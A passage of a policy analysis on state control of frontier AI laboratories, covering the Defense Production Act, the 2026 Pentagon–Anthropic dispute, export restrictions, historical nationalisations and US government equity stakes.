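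The main reply to all these writers is that AI development has never been wholly private. The firms sell to government departments, need official approval for power lines and data centres, and build on decades of publicly funded research. Export rules determine which customers they can serve, as Anthropic found when the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. On this view, the question is on what terms firms should depend on the state, and a public shareholding might at least give taxpayers something in return.

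Huddleston and DeHaven accept much of the description, noting that a "voluntary" sale of shares would not take place on ordinary market terms because the government can affect a company's costs and customers in many other ways. The federal government has already used this kind of influence to acquire stakes elsewhere. According to the American Action Forum's *AI, Brought to You by the Feds*, the Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, partly by converting government loans into shares.

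Opponents of federal stakes reply that the pressure the government already puts on companies is a reason to limit its powers, not to add ownership to them. They want Congress to reject such stakes and define existing powers more tightly, so that officials cannot use regulation, contracts, export controls or informal threats to choose winners. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports them on this point, since the government put heavy pressure on a company in which it had no stake.

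The rejoinder is persuasive against shareholdings, because the government can raise money through tax instead, but less persuasive against licensing. A government that learns of a dangerous model will want to stop its release, and a voluntary framework cannot stop a company that refuses to cooperate. If Congress removed the improvised powers without replacing them, officials would probably improvise again. Huddleston and DeHaven want predictability for companies, and a licence with published tests and a right of appeal would provide more of it than a sudden export ban does.

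## Would an AI laboratory keep its lead under state ownership?

Supporters of a state takeover want the government to acquire the firms' lead over foreign rivals, whereas opponents expect the lead to disappear in the process. This disagreement is about what would happen, so evidence could settle it. No government has yet nationalised a frontier laboratory, so the evidence has to come from smaller conflicts and older technologies.

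### A scenario of pressure, departures and rescue

The most detailed case against a takeover is a thought experiment by jhallard, the former frontier-laboratory employee, and is not meant as a forecast. It begins with a contract dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026. The government uses its priority powers to get an existing model on its own terms. Within three months that model is no longer among the best, and within a year hobbyists may be running something better at home. So the government demands the newest model, which refuses some military and surveillance tasks. Officials can't switch off the refusals because they come from the model's training rather than a separate filter. After a legal fight, the government makes the company retrain the model to remove them.

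The company obeys, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models behave as intended, and the company has to reorganise their teams.

Investors then realise that the state can requisition what they have paid for. They had valued the company at about 25 times its revenue, and the company has ordered billions of dollars' worth of computing power, expecting them to keep investing. When they stop, the government guarantees the company's debts and asks for board seats and more classified work in return. Security clearances divide the workforce, employees' shares lose their value and customers leave, so the laboratory has fallen behind by the time the state controls it.

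| Link | What supports it | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA) | That the threat would work; the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk instead |
| Forced changes | Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use | That the government could lawfully compel retraining |
| Departures | Senior staff left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic; Californian researchers can join a competitor at will | That a government order would have the same effect, and that a few departures would slow the whole laboratory |
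| Loss of investors | Laboratories have relied on outside money to pay for computing power | That political risk would frighten investors away |
| Rescue | Governments have rescued important firms before | That the rescue would come with board seats and clearances |
| Falling behind | Meta could not buy its way to the frontier with high pay | That official oversight would slow research enough to lose the lead |

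Events since February have tested the early links in this chain, but so far the later ones have not followed. The government also restricted one of Anthropic's models in June, yet the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter and released Fable 5.2 in November. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic engineers inside the US National Security Agency are helping with cyber operations against China. Anthropic's investors and at least some of its staff have therefore tolerated both considerable pressure from the state and work on its behalf. The test is only partial, because the government has not forced the company to retrain a model. Anthropic's public resistance may also have kept employees who would have left if it had given in.

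The scenario depends heavily on how much a few people matter. jhallard imagines a laboratory with 200 irreplaceable researchers. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, losing four of 200 equally productive people would slow the work by about 1 per cent. Losing half of all research labour would cut progress to 68 per cent of its former speed, and a rival that kept its pace would then close a seven-month lead in about 22 months. A state owner could offset that loss by supplying 2.3 times as much computing power. But the formula assumes that one researcher can replace another, which jhallard denies. If four particular people hold knowledge that nobody else has, their departure could slow the work by far more than 1 per cent.

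### What a government can transfer

A government that wants a capable and cooperative laboratory can strengthen a willing one that lags behind or pressure a leading one that resists. jhallard describes six ways to do this, most of which move resources that matter less than people.

The government could strengthen a willing laboratory by redirecting chips and electricity to it, or by handing it a working data centre within weeks. It could also transfer datasets, model weights and training methods, but methods developed for one model design may not suit another, and the most valuable know-how is unwritten. Subsidies are usually the quickest form of support to arrange, but they are rarely decisive.

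The government could pressure a leading laboratory by using investigations and threats to lower its value until it accepted a rescue, and then replacing its chief executive. It could also make visas harder to get for the laboratory's foreign researchers, or burden the laboratory with permits, tariffs and environmental rules. jhallard considers regulation mainly destructive, because it slows a laboratory that resists without improving one that cooperates.

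Officials would find it hard to tell whether a state-owned laboratory was keeping its lead. They can see test scores and completed compliance forms, but not which team is likely to lead in six months, so laboratories would have a reason to please officials at the expense of research. Commercial customers limit this problem today by choosing the better model, but a state monopoly would remove that check.

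jhallard also offers an argument against the scenario. If AI takes over most research, a laboratory might come to depend on 15 executives instead of 200 researchers, and governments have decades of experience in handling the executives of defence contractors. A patient government could then take control without losing the lead. On METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, the wait might be short, although speeding up researchers is not the same as replacing them. jhallard thinks waiting may be the likeliest course in the long run, but that politicians have every incentive to act now.

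### Could a state keep the researchers?

The simplest way for a nationalised laboratory to keep its staff would be to pay them more. It need not adopt civil service salaries, because a state-owned enterprise can have its own pay scale. But ministers would have to justify to voters pay packages worth millions of dollars, and cheaper staff may not exist. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a critical commentary on a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Lockwood rejects the paper's suggestion that the government could find "more affordable mission-driven staff" for AI, citing what Meta and OpenAI pay. Keeping staff would be easier in the case Schneier and Sanders have in mind, where investors have already given up on the companies, because employees' shares would be worth little and fewer rich employers would be hiring.

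A state can also offer researchers secret problems to work on and a national purpose. jhallard observes that leading researchers often care more about mission than money, which supports this reply as much as it supports the original argument. But the same mission may attract some researchers and repel others, especially at a company whose founders left their previous employer over safety.

A more forceful option is for the government to take over every leading firm at once, so that researchers cannot resign and join a domestic rival. They could still retire, teach, move abroad or, unless the government forbade it, start a new company. The takeover would also end the competition that jhallard credits with keeping the laboratories fast.

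Leaving the managers in place would probably disturb the work least. But a government takes over a laboratory in order to direct it, and the more faithfully it keeps a promise not to interfere, the less it gains from ownership beyond the power to intervene later.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI researchers would leave under state ownership, but a change of management at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, provides a rough comparison. *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (Physics Today, 2006) reports that about 95 per cent of employees responded to job offers from the new management team in 2006, which eased fears of a mass departure. Some of those responses may have been refusals, however, and these employees had already chosen to work on government weapons.

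### Rolls-Royce, 1971–1987

Rolls-Royce is the most encouraging case for supporters of a takeover, because the British government owned it for 16 years without destroying its technology. In 1968 the company won an order from the US aircraft maker Lockheed for the RB211, a large jet engine with three shafts instead of two. The company had agreed to a low fixed price with heavy penalties for delay (Lazonick and Prencipe, 2002, *Corporate Governance, Innovation, and Competitive Performance in the Commercial Turbofan Industry*). By November 1970 the estimated launch cost had risen from £65.5 million to £135 million. Rolls-Royce went into receivership on 4 February 1971, and the government announced the same day that it would buy the aero-engine business.

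Jet engines were a mature technology by then, but the three-shaft design was unproven. The company had two strong American rivals, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. It had bought its main British competitor in 1966, so engineers who wanted to leave had few places to go without emigrating. Many did not want to leave anyway. In 1964, more than a third of the workers at its Derby factory had been there since before the Second World War.

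The government almost cancelled the engine. The aviation minister told Parliament that Britain could remain a major engine maker without it. The defence minister then commissioned a study from veteran Rolls-Royce engineers, who estimated that solving the engine's problems would take another six months and £120 million. One of them, Stanley Hooker, came out of retirement to lead the work, and he and two colleagues who were well over 70 solved the problems. Hansard (1974), the record of Parliament, gives the government's cost of developing the engine and producing the first 555 as £142 million, below the £170 million forecast in 1972, although the two estimates are not fully comparable.

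Ministers had promised to leave Rolls-Royce's managers alone. A 1971 memorandum, printed in Hansard (1974), asked the board to behave as far as possible as though the company were private. The board needed the government's consent to enter new fields or sell a large part of the business and, according to Lazonick and Prencipe, had to refer investments above £25 million. The arrangement mostly lasted, with some exceptions. In June 1974 an MP asked whether the government would compensate Rolls-Royce for requiring it to cancel engine contracts with Chile, and the industry minister, Tony Benn, said no. Here the state used its ownership to decide what a company's products could be used for, a decision the Pentagon also wanted to make about Claude.

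The takeover of Rolls-Royce was expensive. The government put in £508 million of equity between 1971 and 1982, and £603.9 million towards engine programmes by March 1985 (Hansard, 1986). The company repaid its government loans but paid no dividends (Hansard, 1987). The government also received £88.7 million in levies, plus the proceeds of the first 555 RB211 engines. Ministers told Parliament in 1986 that those proceeds were £30 million, and in 1987 that they were £330 million. Only the second figure is plausible, since £30 million would be about £54,000 an engine, roughly a quarter of the original price. In May 1987 the government sold the company for £1.36 billion. That was more than the equity it had put in, but prices had risen about fivefold since 1971.

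Rolls-Royce kept its technology under state ownership but struggled to sell it. It lost £193 million in 1983, during a severe recession in civil aviation. The next year it accepted a junior role in a large General Electric engine, which would have kept it out of the fastest-growing part of the market. It reversed that decision only in 1986. Its share of the world market for civil engines rose from 5 per cent at privatisation to 20 per cent by 1990. This growth happened under private ownership, but it came from the RB211, an engine that had survived because of public money.

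Rolls-Royce was bankrupt when the state took it over in 1971, so its case suggests that a state can preserve the skills of a laboratory that has run out of money. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a state took over a thriving one.

### The US atomic monopoly, 1946–1954

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for government control of the production, ownership and use of the material for bombs and reactors. A new civilian commission took over the nuclear programme, which had cost about $30 billion in today's money during the war, from the Army. Because the government already owned the programme, the case shows whether a state monopoly can keep scientists and a technical lead, but not what happens when a state takes over a private firm. The technology was immature, and only a few primitive bombs existed. The law ruled out domestic rivals, so the Soviet Union was the only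 competitor that mattered.

Staff did leave, though before the monopoly began. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes a "mass exodus" from the laboratory in 1945, as universities tempted scientists away with large salaries. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, so many experienced weapon makers had gone that the Army concluded Los Alamos had lost, at least for a time, the ability to keep the more complex type of bomb ready for use. This is good evidence for jhallard's claim that a laboratory can keep its buildings and lose its abilities. The cause was different, however, because the war that had given the scientists a reason to be there was over.

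The Army responded by improving housing and utilities and moving routine assembly work elsewhere. In a 1954 statement reprinted in Los Alamos Science (1983), the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, said that the staff had grown from 1,200 in 1946 to 3,000 in 1954, and that many senior wartime scientists had come back as consultants, often for months at a time. He also said the laboratory had developed every successful US hydrogen bomb. Bradbury was defending the laboratory against a critical book, so his figures are more reliable than his praise. The figures suggest that a state laboratory can rebuild its staff, given several years. The United States had that time because the first Soviet test did not come until 1949, but a seven-month lead would have been lost during such a recovery.

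Congress loosened the government's monopoly on atomic energy in 1954. Critics had complained that it left too little room for private enterprise, overemphasised military uses and kept too much secret, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. *Atomic Energy Acts*, another entry, adds that extreme secrecy made less sense after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. The new law let companies own reactors, but the government kept control of weapons and, until 1964, title to the fuel.

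The nuclear monopoly produced the bombs the government wanted, and its critics objected mainly to its effects outside weapons. Congress could separate power stations from warheads, but AI would be harder to divide this way because the same model can write business software and find weaknesses in a foreign network.

### The Landsat satellites, 1984–1992

Landsat, a series of US government satellites that have photographed the Earth's land since 1972, moved in the opposite direction, from government to private operation. According to Williamson (1997), in *The Landsat Legacy*, the government tried to prepare for the change by charging more for its images. In 1981 the price of a typical image rose from $200 to $650, and sales fell. They fell again after another increase in 1983. In 1984 EOSAT, a new company formed by RCA and Hughes Aircraft, took over running the satellites and selling their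 images. This was privatisation only in the looser sense of contracting out a service.

The cameras worked well, but the market was immature. Running the system cost $25–40 million a year, and sales could cover about $10 million of that. The government had promised a $250 million subsidy to help EOSAT build two more satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat*. The Reagan administration then declined to pay as agreed, and after years of dispute the contract shrank to one satellite. Landsat came close to shutting down several times for lack of a few million dollars.

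EOSAT had no comparable civilian rival when it started, but France launched its SPOT satellite in 1986. SPOT took sharper pictures and could photograph the same place again within days. The French government had developed it, and a subsidised commercial company ran it. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission contrasts those subsidies with EOSAT's repeated financial crises. The French company's energetic selling enlarged the whole market, and EOSAT's sales grew too.

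The *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984* declared the United States the world leader in remote sensing. Eight years later, the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* found that uncertainty over funding and organisation had put that leadership in jeopardy. It gave up on full commercialisation for the foreseeable future and moved the Landsat programme to NASA and the Department of Defense. The programme also had problems under public management. Landsat 6, which EOSAT was to operate, failed to reach orbit in 1993, and the Defense Department withdrew that December after a disagreement over the budget. The programme recovered, launching new satellites in 1999 and 2013. In the meantime it depended on Landsat 5, which worked from 1984 until 2011.

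Landsat is weak evidence that private operators lose a technical lead, because its private operator, EOSAT, worked under unusual constraints. EOSAT had to offer its basic images to everyone on equal terms, and the government, its largest customer, would not commit to paying for the system. Private firms did better when they could design satellites for their own customers. In January 1993, the start-up WorldView obtained a licence for a satellite that would show details three metres across, compared with 30 metres for Landsat.

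Funding disputes endangered the Landsat satellite programme both under a private operator and after its return to the government. Congress and the White House disagreed in the first period, and NASA and the Defense Department in the second. A nationalised AI laboratory that lost its commercial customers could face similar disputes every year.

### What would settle the question

These technologies changed much more slowly than AI does. The RB211 was still the basis of Rolls-Royce's large engines in 1990, more than 20 years after Lockheed ordered it. An owner could disrupt such a project for a year and still have something valuable. A frontier model can be overtaken within three months, and the methods used to train it may be outdated soon after. Also, none of the three cases involved a government seizing a thriving private leader whose staff could leave for a nearby competitor. For both reasons,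 the cases probably understate the danger of taking over an AI laboratory. They might overstate it if AI systems could do the work of the researchers who left.

Comparing a laboratory's performance before and after a takeover would settle the question. Independent testers would compare its best internal model with the best model elsewhere, over at least two generations of models. They would have to adjust for computing power, because a state could hide a loss of skill by buying more chips. They would also need a list, made before the takeover, of the researchers the laboratory considered essential, and a count of how many remained two years later. If the lead survived without extra computing power, jhallard's scenario would be wrong about that laboratory. If the lead shrank while the researchers stayed, official oversight would be a more likely cause than departures.

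Some useful evidence can be gathered without nationalising a laboratory. AI firms already do classified work, and they could report how often people on those projects resign and how long the projects take compared with similar commercial ones. That would test two of the scenario's weakest assumptions, that work would slow down and that staff would leave. The results would probably look better than those of a real takeover, because people who accept classified work are likely to mind it least.

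## How much can a state direct without full ownership?

If a government could get what it needs from a laboratory through law, contracts and pressure, it would have no reason to risk the laboratory's lead by taking it over. Supporters of a takeover doubt that these tools would be enough. In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that they could be and probably would be. They predicted that the US government would gradually add control over frontier laboratories as its security concerns grew, with total nationalisation only as a last resort, a process they called soft nationalisation. The government has since tried several of the tools they had in mind, most of them in 2026, so there is now some evidence to test their prediction.

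### The soft nationalisation thesis

Cheng and Katzke sorted the government's options into thirteen sets of policy levers, covering areas such as oversight, customers, computing power, staff, cybersecurity and shareholdings. Each set ranges from ordinary regulation to near-direct control. They expected Washington to combine whichever levers seemed sufficient at the time. In their mildest scenario, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers in 2027 by offering salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. In a more serious one, US intelligence learns in 2029 of major Chinese breakthroughs in AI.

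Cheng and Katzke doubted a full takeover for practical reasons. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories are part of much larger businesses. The government could hardly buy one of these companies whole, and would struggle to separate the laboratory from the rest. This argument is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI. Cheng and Katzke also argue that the government wants only certain kinds of control over any laboratory, mainly over cyberwarfare, weapons and China's access to the technology, and that it can get these without owning anything.

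One objection is that share prices and lawsuits would not deter a government convinced that superintelligence would decide the future. Cheng and Katzke accept that total nationalisation might eventually happen, but they expect politicians to take several years to become that worried and to try lesser measures in the meantime. Their thesis is therefore mainly about the order of events. It is hard to refute because almost any intervention short of a takeover fits it. It would count against the thesis if a government took over before trying the lesser measures, or kept giving up control it had gained.

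### Four powers in the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the broadest US law for directing firms the government does not own. Congress wrote it with steel and tanks in mind, but Baker (2021), a former chief judge of the highest US military appeals court, concludes in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that it also covers AI. The four powers that matter most for AI laboratories are listed below, from least to most forceful.

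The mildest power in the US Defense Production Act is the power to collect information. Title VII lets the government survey an industry, using subpoenas if necessary. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers of powerful AI models report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The Trump administration has since cancelled that requirement.

Title I lets the government place priority orders, which a firm must fill before anyone else's. According to Baker, the Defense Department uses this power more than 300,000 times a year. An agency could use it to get access to a model before other customers. That would not have helped the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected only to the terms.

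Title I also lets the president make a firm accept a contract it does not want. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, think this power covers products that the firm does not normally make. Baker argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly, and it did not. The Commerce Department's rules let a firm refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

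The most sweeping power is allocation. The president may distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper. Presidents have seldom used it since, although the first Trump administration and the Biden administration redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. For AI, a president might reserve chips or cloud computing for government work. To control the general civilian market in a material, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met.

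### An existing model or a retrained one?

In February 2026, the Pentagon was threatening to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined two demands the Pentagon might make. It concluded that whether the Act could compel Anthropic to meet them depended on whether the government wanted a product that already existed.

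The first possible demand was for the same Claude model without the contract terms that ban autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government would argue that it wanted the same product on different terms. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations help Anthropic somewhat, because they let a firm refuse a priority order from a buyer who rejects its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. The government could also rely on its allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of that power arguably favours the government, though neither side could be sure of winning.

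The second possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing such work. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly let the government order one. The government could argue that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but the Supreme Court has recently been reluctant to find vast powers in ambiguous laws. The free speech question is also unsettled. If a company's choices in training a model count as expression, an order to retrain might force it to express values it rejects.

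Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a procedural law, whereas the DPA expressly grants power, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic. But a court might still hesitate to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

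This legal difference affects how useful the DPA is. The government's position is much stronger when it demands an existing model than when it tries to direct development of the next one, but competitors may overtake an existing model within months. In jhallard's scenario, the government moves within a year from demanding existing models to directing development, which is the step a court would be most likely to block.

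A company that received an order would probably comply under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and within days ask a court to suspend the order. The government may never need to issue one. Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can be enough to get results, although it was not enough with Anthropic.

### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December through one sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the stopgap spending law containing that sentence by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and the president signed it in early September. The act is still in force in early December 2026, but most of it will lapse within days unless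 Congress extends it again.

The Defense Production Act could well lapse briefly again. It lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, although Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* notes that they can arguably place new orders under old ones. If the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic in October 2025 instead of February 2026, it would have had little power to carry out the threat. A few provisions never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* explains. One is the section on reviewing foreign takeovers, which the government used to obtain its golden share in U.S. Steel.

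The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031. It would let the president use Title I's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August it had no counterpart in the Senate. The new condition would still leave presidents some discretion, because they declare national emergencies themselves.

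Presidents have also read "national defence" broadly. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest project funded under the act was a pipeline carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. That spending comes under Title III, which authorises loans, purchases and subsidies rather than commands. The Defense Department asked Congress for about $30.4 billion for work under the act in the 2027 financial year.

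### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the courts

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two restrictions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the DPA if he did not agree by that Friday. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

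Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk instead of using the DPA. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the military could not do without Claude and the second implied that Claude was a danger to the military.

The government made the designation under two laws, and courts have since ruled differently on each. In August, a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear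 the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals ruling helps a government get rid of a supplier, but not make the supplier change its product, which was the Pentagon's original aim. The ruling's reasoning could also apply to other AI companies, since any developer that keeps updating a model can influence it. A government worried about that influence would want to keep a copy of the weights on its own computers or own the developer.

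Anthropic kept working for the state despite the dispute, including through its engineers inside the National Security Agency. The government therefore got much of what it wanted by agreement, even though the company was resisting it elsewhere.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The order achieved more in a day than months of pressure from the Pentagon, but it required much less, because Anthropic only had to stop supplying the models and did not have to make or change anything.

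The Cairo Review describes the decision as improvised. Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models, reportedly told officials that users might be able to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. The government published no evidence, and it remained unclear which agency had the authority to decide. Cloud companies may become informal regulators because they can see how customers use a model and have their own contacts in Washington.

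Sudden restrictions may also drive away foreign customers. A foreign bank or ministry that might lose its AI model overnight has a reason to prefer a Chinese model that it can download and keep. The Cairo Review predicts that some customers will do so, but gives no figures for how many already have.

### Voluntary access and the White House accord

The same month, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials test the models under classified conditions, with protections for company secrets. The order explicitly rejects a licensing system. The White House had withdrawn an earlier version in late May, which suggests the administration was divided over how far to go.

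In practice, companies may find the invitation difficult to decline. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access and regular consultation before major launches. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Other companies had seen Anthropic lose two models for 19 days, which gave them good reason to cooperate.

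The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which risks officials test for, or what happens to a company that refuses.

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). Its commitments are voluntary but now have deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. The accord may still change how companies behave, because missing a public deadline would embarrass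 a signatory in front of a government that can restrict its products.

### How well did the prediction hold up?

Cheng and Katzke were right about the direction of change. The US government has gained influence over the laboratories since 2024 by using many different tools, without taking over any laboratory.

They were less accurate about the steps. The Cairo Review expects a similar escalation, in which the government first gains visibility, then makes releases depend on its permission, then brings the laboratories into its own operations, and considers a takeover only if all this fails. Events have not followed that order. Claude was in classified systems before the government had any power over its release. Compulsory reporting came early and then disappeared. The government forced a product off the market months before it obtained a promise of outside audits. The immediate causes, a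 dispute over contract terms and a warning from a cloud company, were also more mundane than a Chinese breakthrough.

Cheng and Katzke's thesis also relies on the assumption that the government would avoid measures that held back American AI research, because it wanted to stay ahead of China. Labelling a leading laboratory a security risk and withdrawing its best products do not obviously serve that aim, even if neither stopped the research.

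"Soft nationalisation" also suggests more control than the government has. Statisticians classify a company by who sets its general policy, and by that test Anthropic and OpenAI are still private. The government can delay their products, but it does not choose their directors or set their budgets. The claim that total nationalisation would come only as a last resort is still untested, because no administration has tried all the alternatives and seen them fail.

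### How China steers its laboratories

The Chinese government has less need to improvise because it already supervises its companies closely. They must register their models and comply with data rules and security reviews. Officials can also give informal guidance, which a company would be unwise to ignore. The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering" rather than nationalisation.

Computing capacity gives the state another form of influence. The agency that oversees China's largest state-owned enterprises is pressing them to build more computing capacity. The current five-year plan provides for government purchases and leasing of computing services, along with model evaluation and national monitoring. US export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so a private laboratory has a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever allocates them. The state is also a large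 customer, and it can favour models that meet its technical standards.

Small shareholdings can give a state disproportionate influence. In August 2021, Reuters reported that a state-backed investor had taken 1 per cent of a key Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and one of the subsidiary's three board seats. ByteDance owns TikTok and is now one of China's main AI developers. A 1 per cent shareholder could not normally expect to appoint a director, so the stake works more like a golden share than an investment.

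Close supervision does not guarantee good research, and too much of it could drive away the researchers China needs. Chinese policy documents emphasise attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms, which suggests that officials see this risk. The documents are better evidence of what officials intend than of how laboratories work from day to day. The American lead is not a reliable measure of the Chinese system either, because China's shortage of chips is at least as likely to explain it as state steering is.

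The Cairo Review expects that if steering failed, Beijing would tighten licences, require laboratories to give the government access and force them into partnerships with state bodies before it expropriated any of them. A takeover might follow if one laboratory became indispensable and refused to cooperate, or during a crisis over Taiwan. So Beijing, like Washington, would probably treat nationalisation as a last resort, although it has far more alternatives to try first than Washington does.

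The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, even though China's government has more power over its laboratories than the American government has over its own. American laboratories are much more involved. A state with the power to command a firm may see no need to use it, while another state can obtain similar help through contracts.

### What the United States has bought

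Since mid-2025, the US government has also become a part-owner of several technology and mining companies. Its three best-known holdings work very differently.

| Company | Stake | Price | What say the government has | Probable legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9 per cent | $8.9 billion, from subsidies already awarded | No board seat; it votes with the board on most matters | CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories |
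| MP Materials | 15 per cent, including warrants (rights to buy more shares) | $400 million | Influence mainly as a customer that also guarantees a minimum price | DPA, Title III |
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | A condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company | Vetoes over moving abroad, cutting promised investment and relocating jobs | DPA, review of foreign takeovers |

The size of a government's stake in a company does not reliably show how much control it has. Intel announced in August 2025 that the U.S. government would be a passive investor, so the government has almost no say in running the company despite owning nearly a tenth of it. Its share in U.S. Steel carries no comparable financial stake, yet the administration used that share to keep a plant open.

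The government may even have lost some control over Intel by becoming a shareholder. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, explains that Intel was behind schedule on a factory in Ohio and might have had to return some of its subsidy. Instead, the Commerce Department paid the money sooner and released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant in exchange for shares. The government thereby gave up a contractual right to have factories built, and its shares do not give it the power to require them. Harrell thinks the deal probably complies with the letter of the CHIPS Act but not its spirit.

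The Defense Department bought shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and plans to turn them into magnets, but its contracts with the company matter more. The department guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output and agreed to buy its magnets. These promises give the company a reason to produce what the government needs, and the department could have made them without buying shares. The shares let taxpayers benefit if the company succeeds.

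The U.S. government has owned shares in companies before, but mostly in emergencies. In the 1930s a federal agency held stakes in about half the country's banks. Washington took warrants in Chrysler in 1980 and sold them at a profit in 1983, and it bought stakes in banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009. It generally planned to give up these holdings once the crisis was over, whereas its golden share in U.S. Steel has no end date.

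### Are these stakes legal?

Harrell argued in August 2025 that hardly any laws expressly allow the government to take shares in a company, but that several are written broadly enough that they do not forbid it if the company agrees. For instance, Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president "make provision" for purchases and for developing production capacity.

A year later, Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the Pentagon's holdings. These also include 10 per cent of Trilogy Metals, 40 per cent of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc and a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's rocket-motor business. Press has three main reasons for thinking that the DPA does not authorise such purchases:

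- The White House asked Congress for explicit authority to take stakes, and Congress did not grant it.
- Title III requires the president to make formal findings, and Congress to approve spending above $50 million. The MP Materials stake cost eight times that amount, and the government has not disclosed any findings or a waiver.
- The original act dealt with taking property in a separate title, which Congress let expire in 1953. That title would have been largely unnecessary if Title III already let the government acquire interests in companies.

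Press has the better argument on the DPA, because he considers its definitions and procedures as well as its broad wording. But Harrell is probably right about the practical result, since a company that has just received hundreds of millions of dollars is unlikely to sue. Press thinks the most likely challenger is a competitor that loses a contract to a firm the Pentagon partly owns, which could claim that the Pentagon had a financial interest in the outcome. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would settle part of the question by authorising stakes through a single Pentagon office and limiting their size and purpose.

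None of these deals is an easy model for a frontier laboratory. Anthropic has no overdue chip factory for the government to excuse and no foreign buyer waiting for approval. A stake the size of the government's 9.9 per cent in Intel would also cost far more. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February, so the same share would be worth about $38 billion. Press would allow the government to invest only where private markets have failed to provide money, and frontier AI has so far had plenty. A stake meant to give the public a share of AI profits would therefore need its own law.

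### What none of these tools secures

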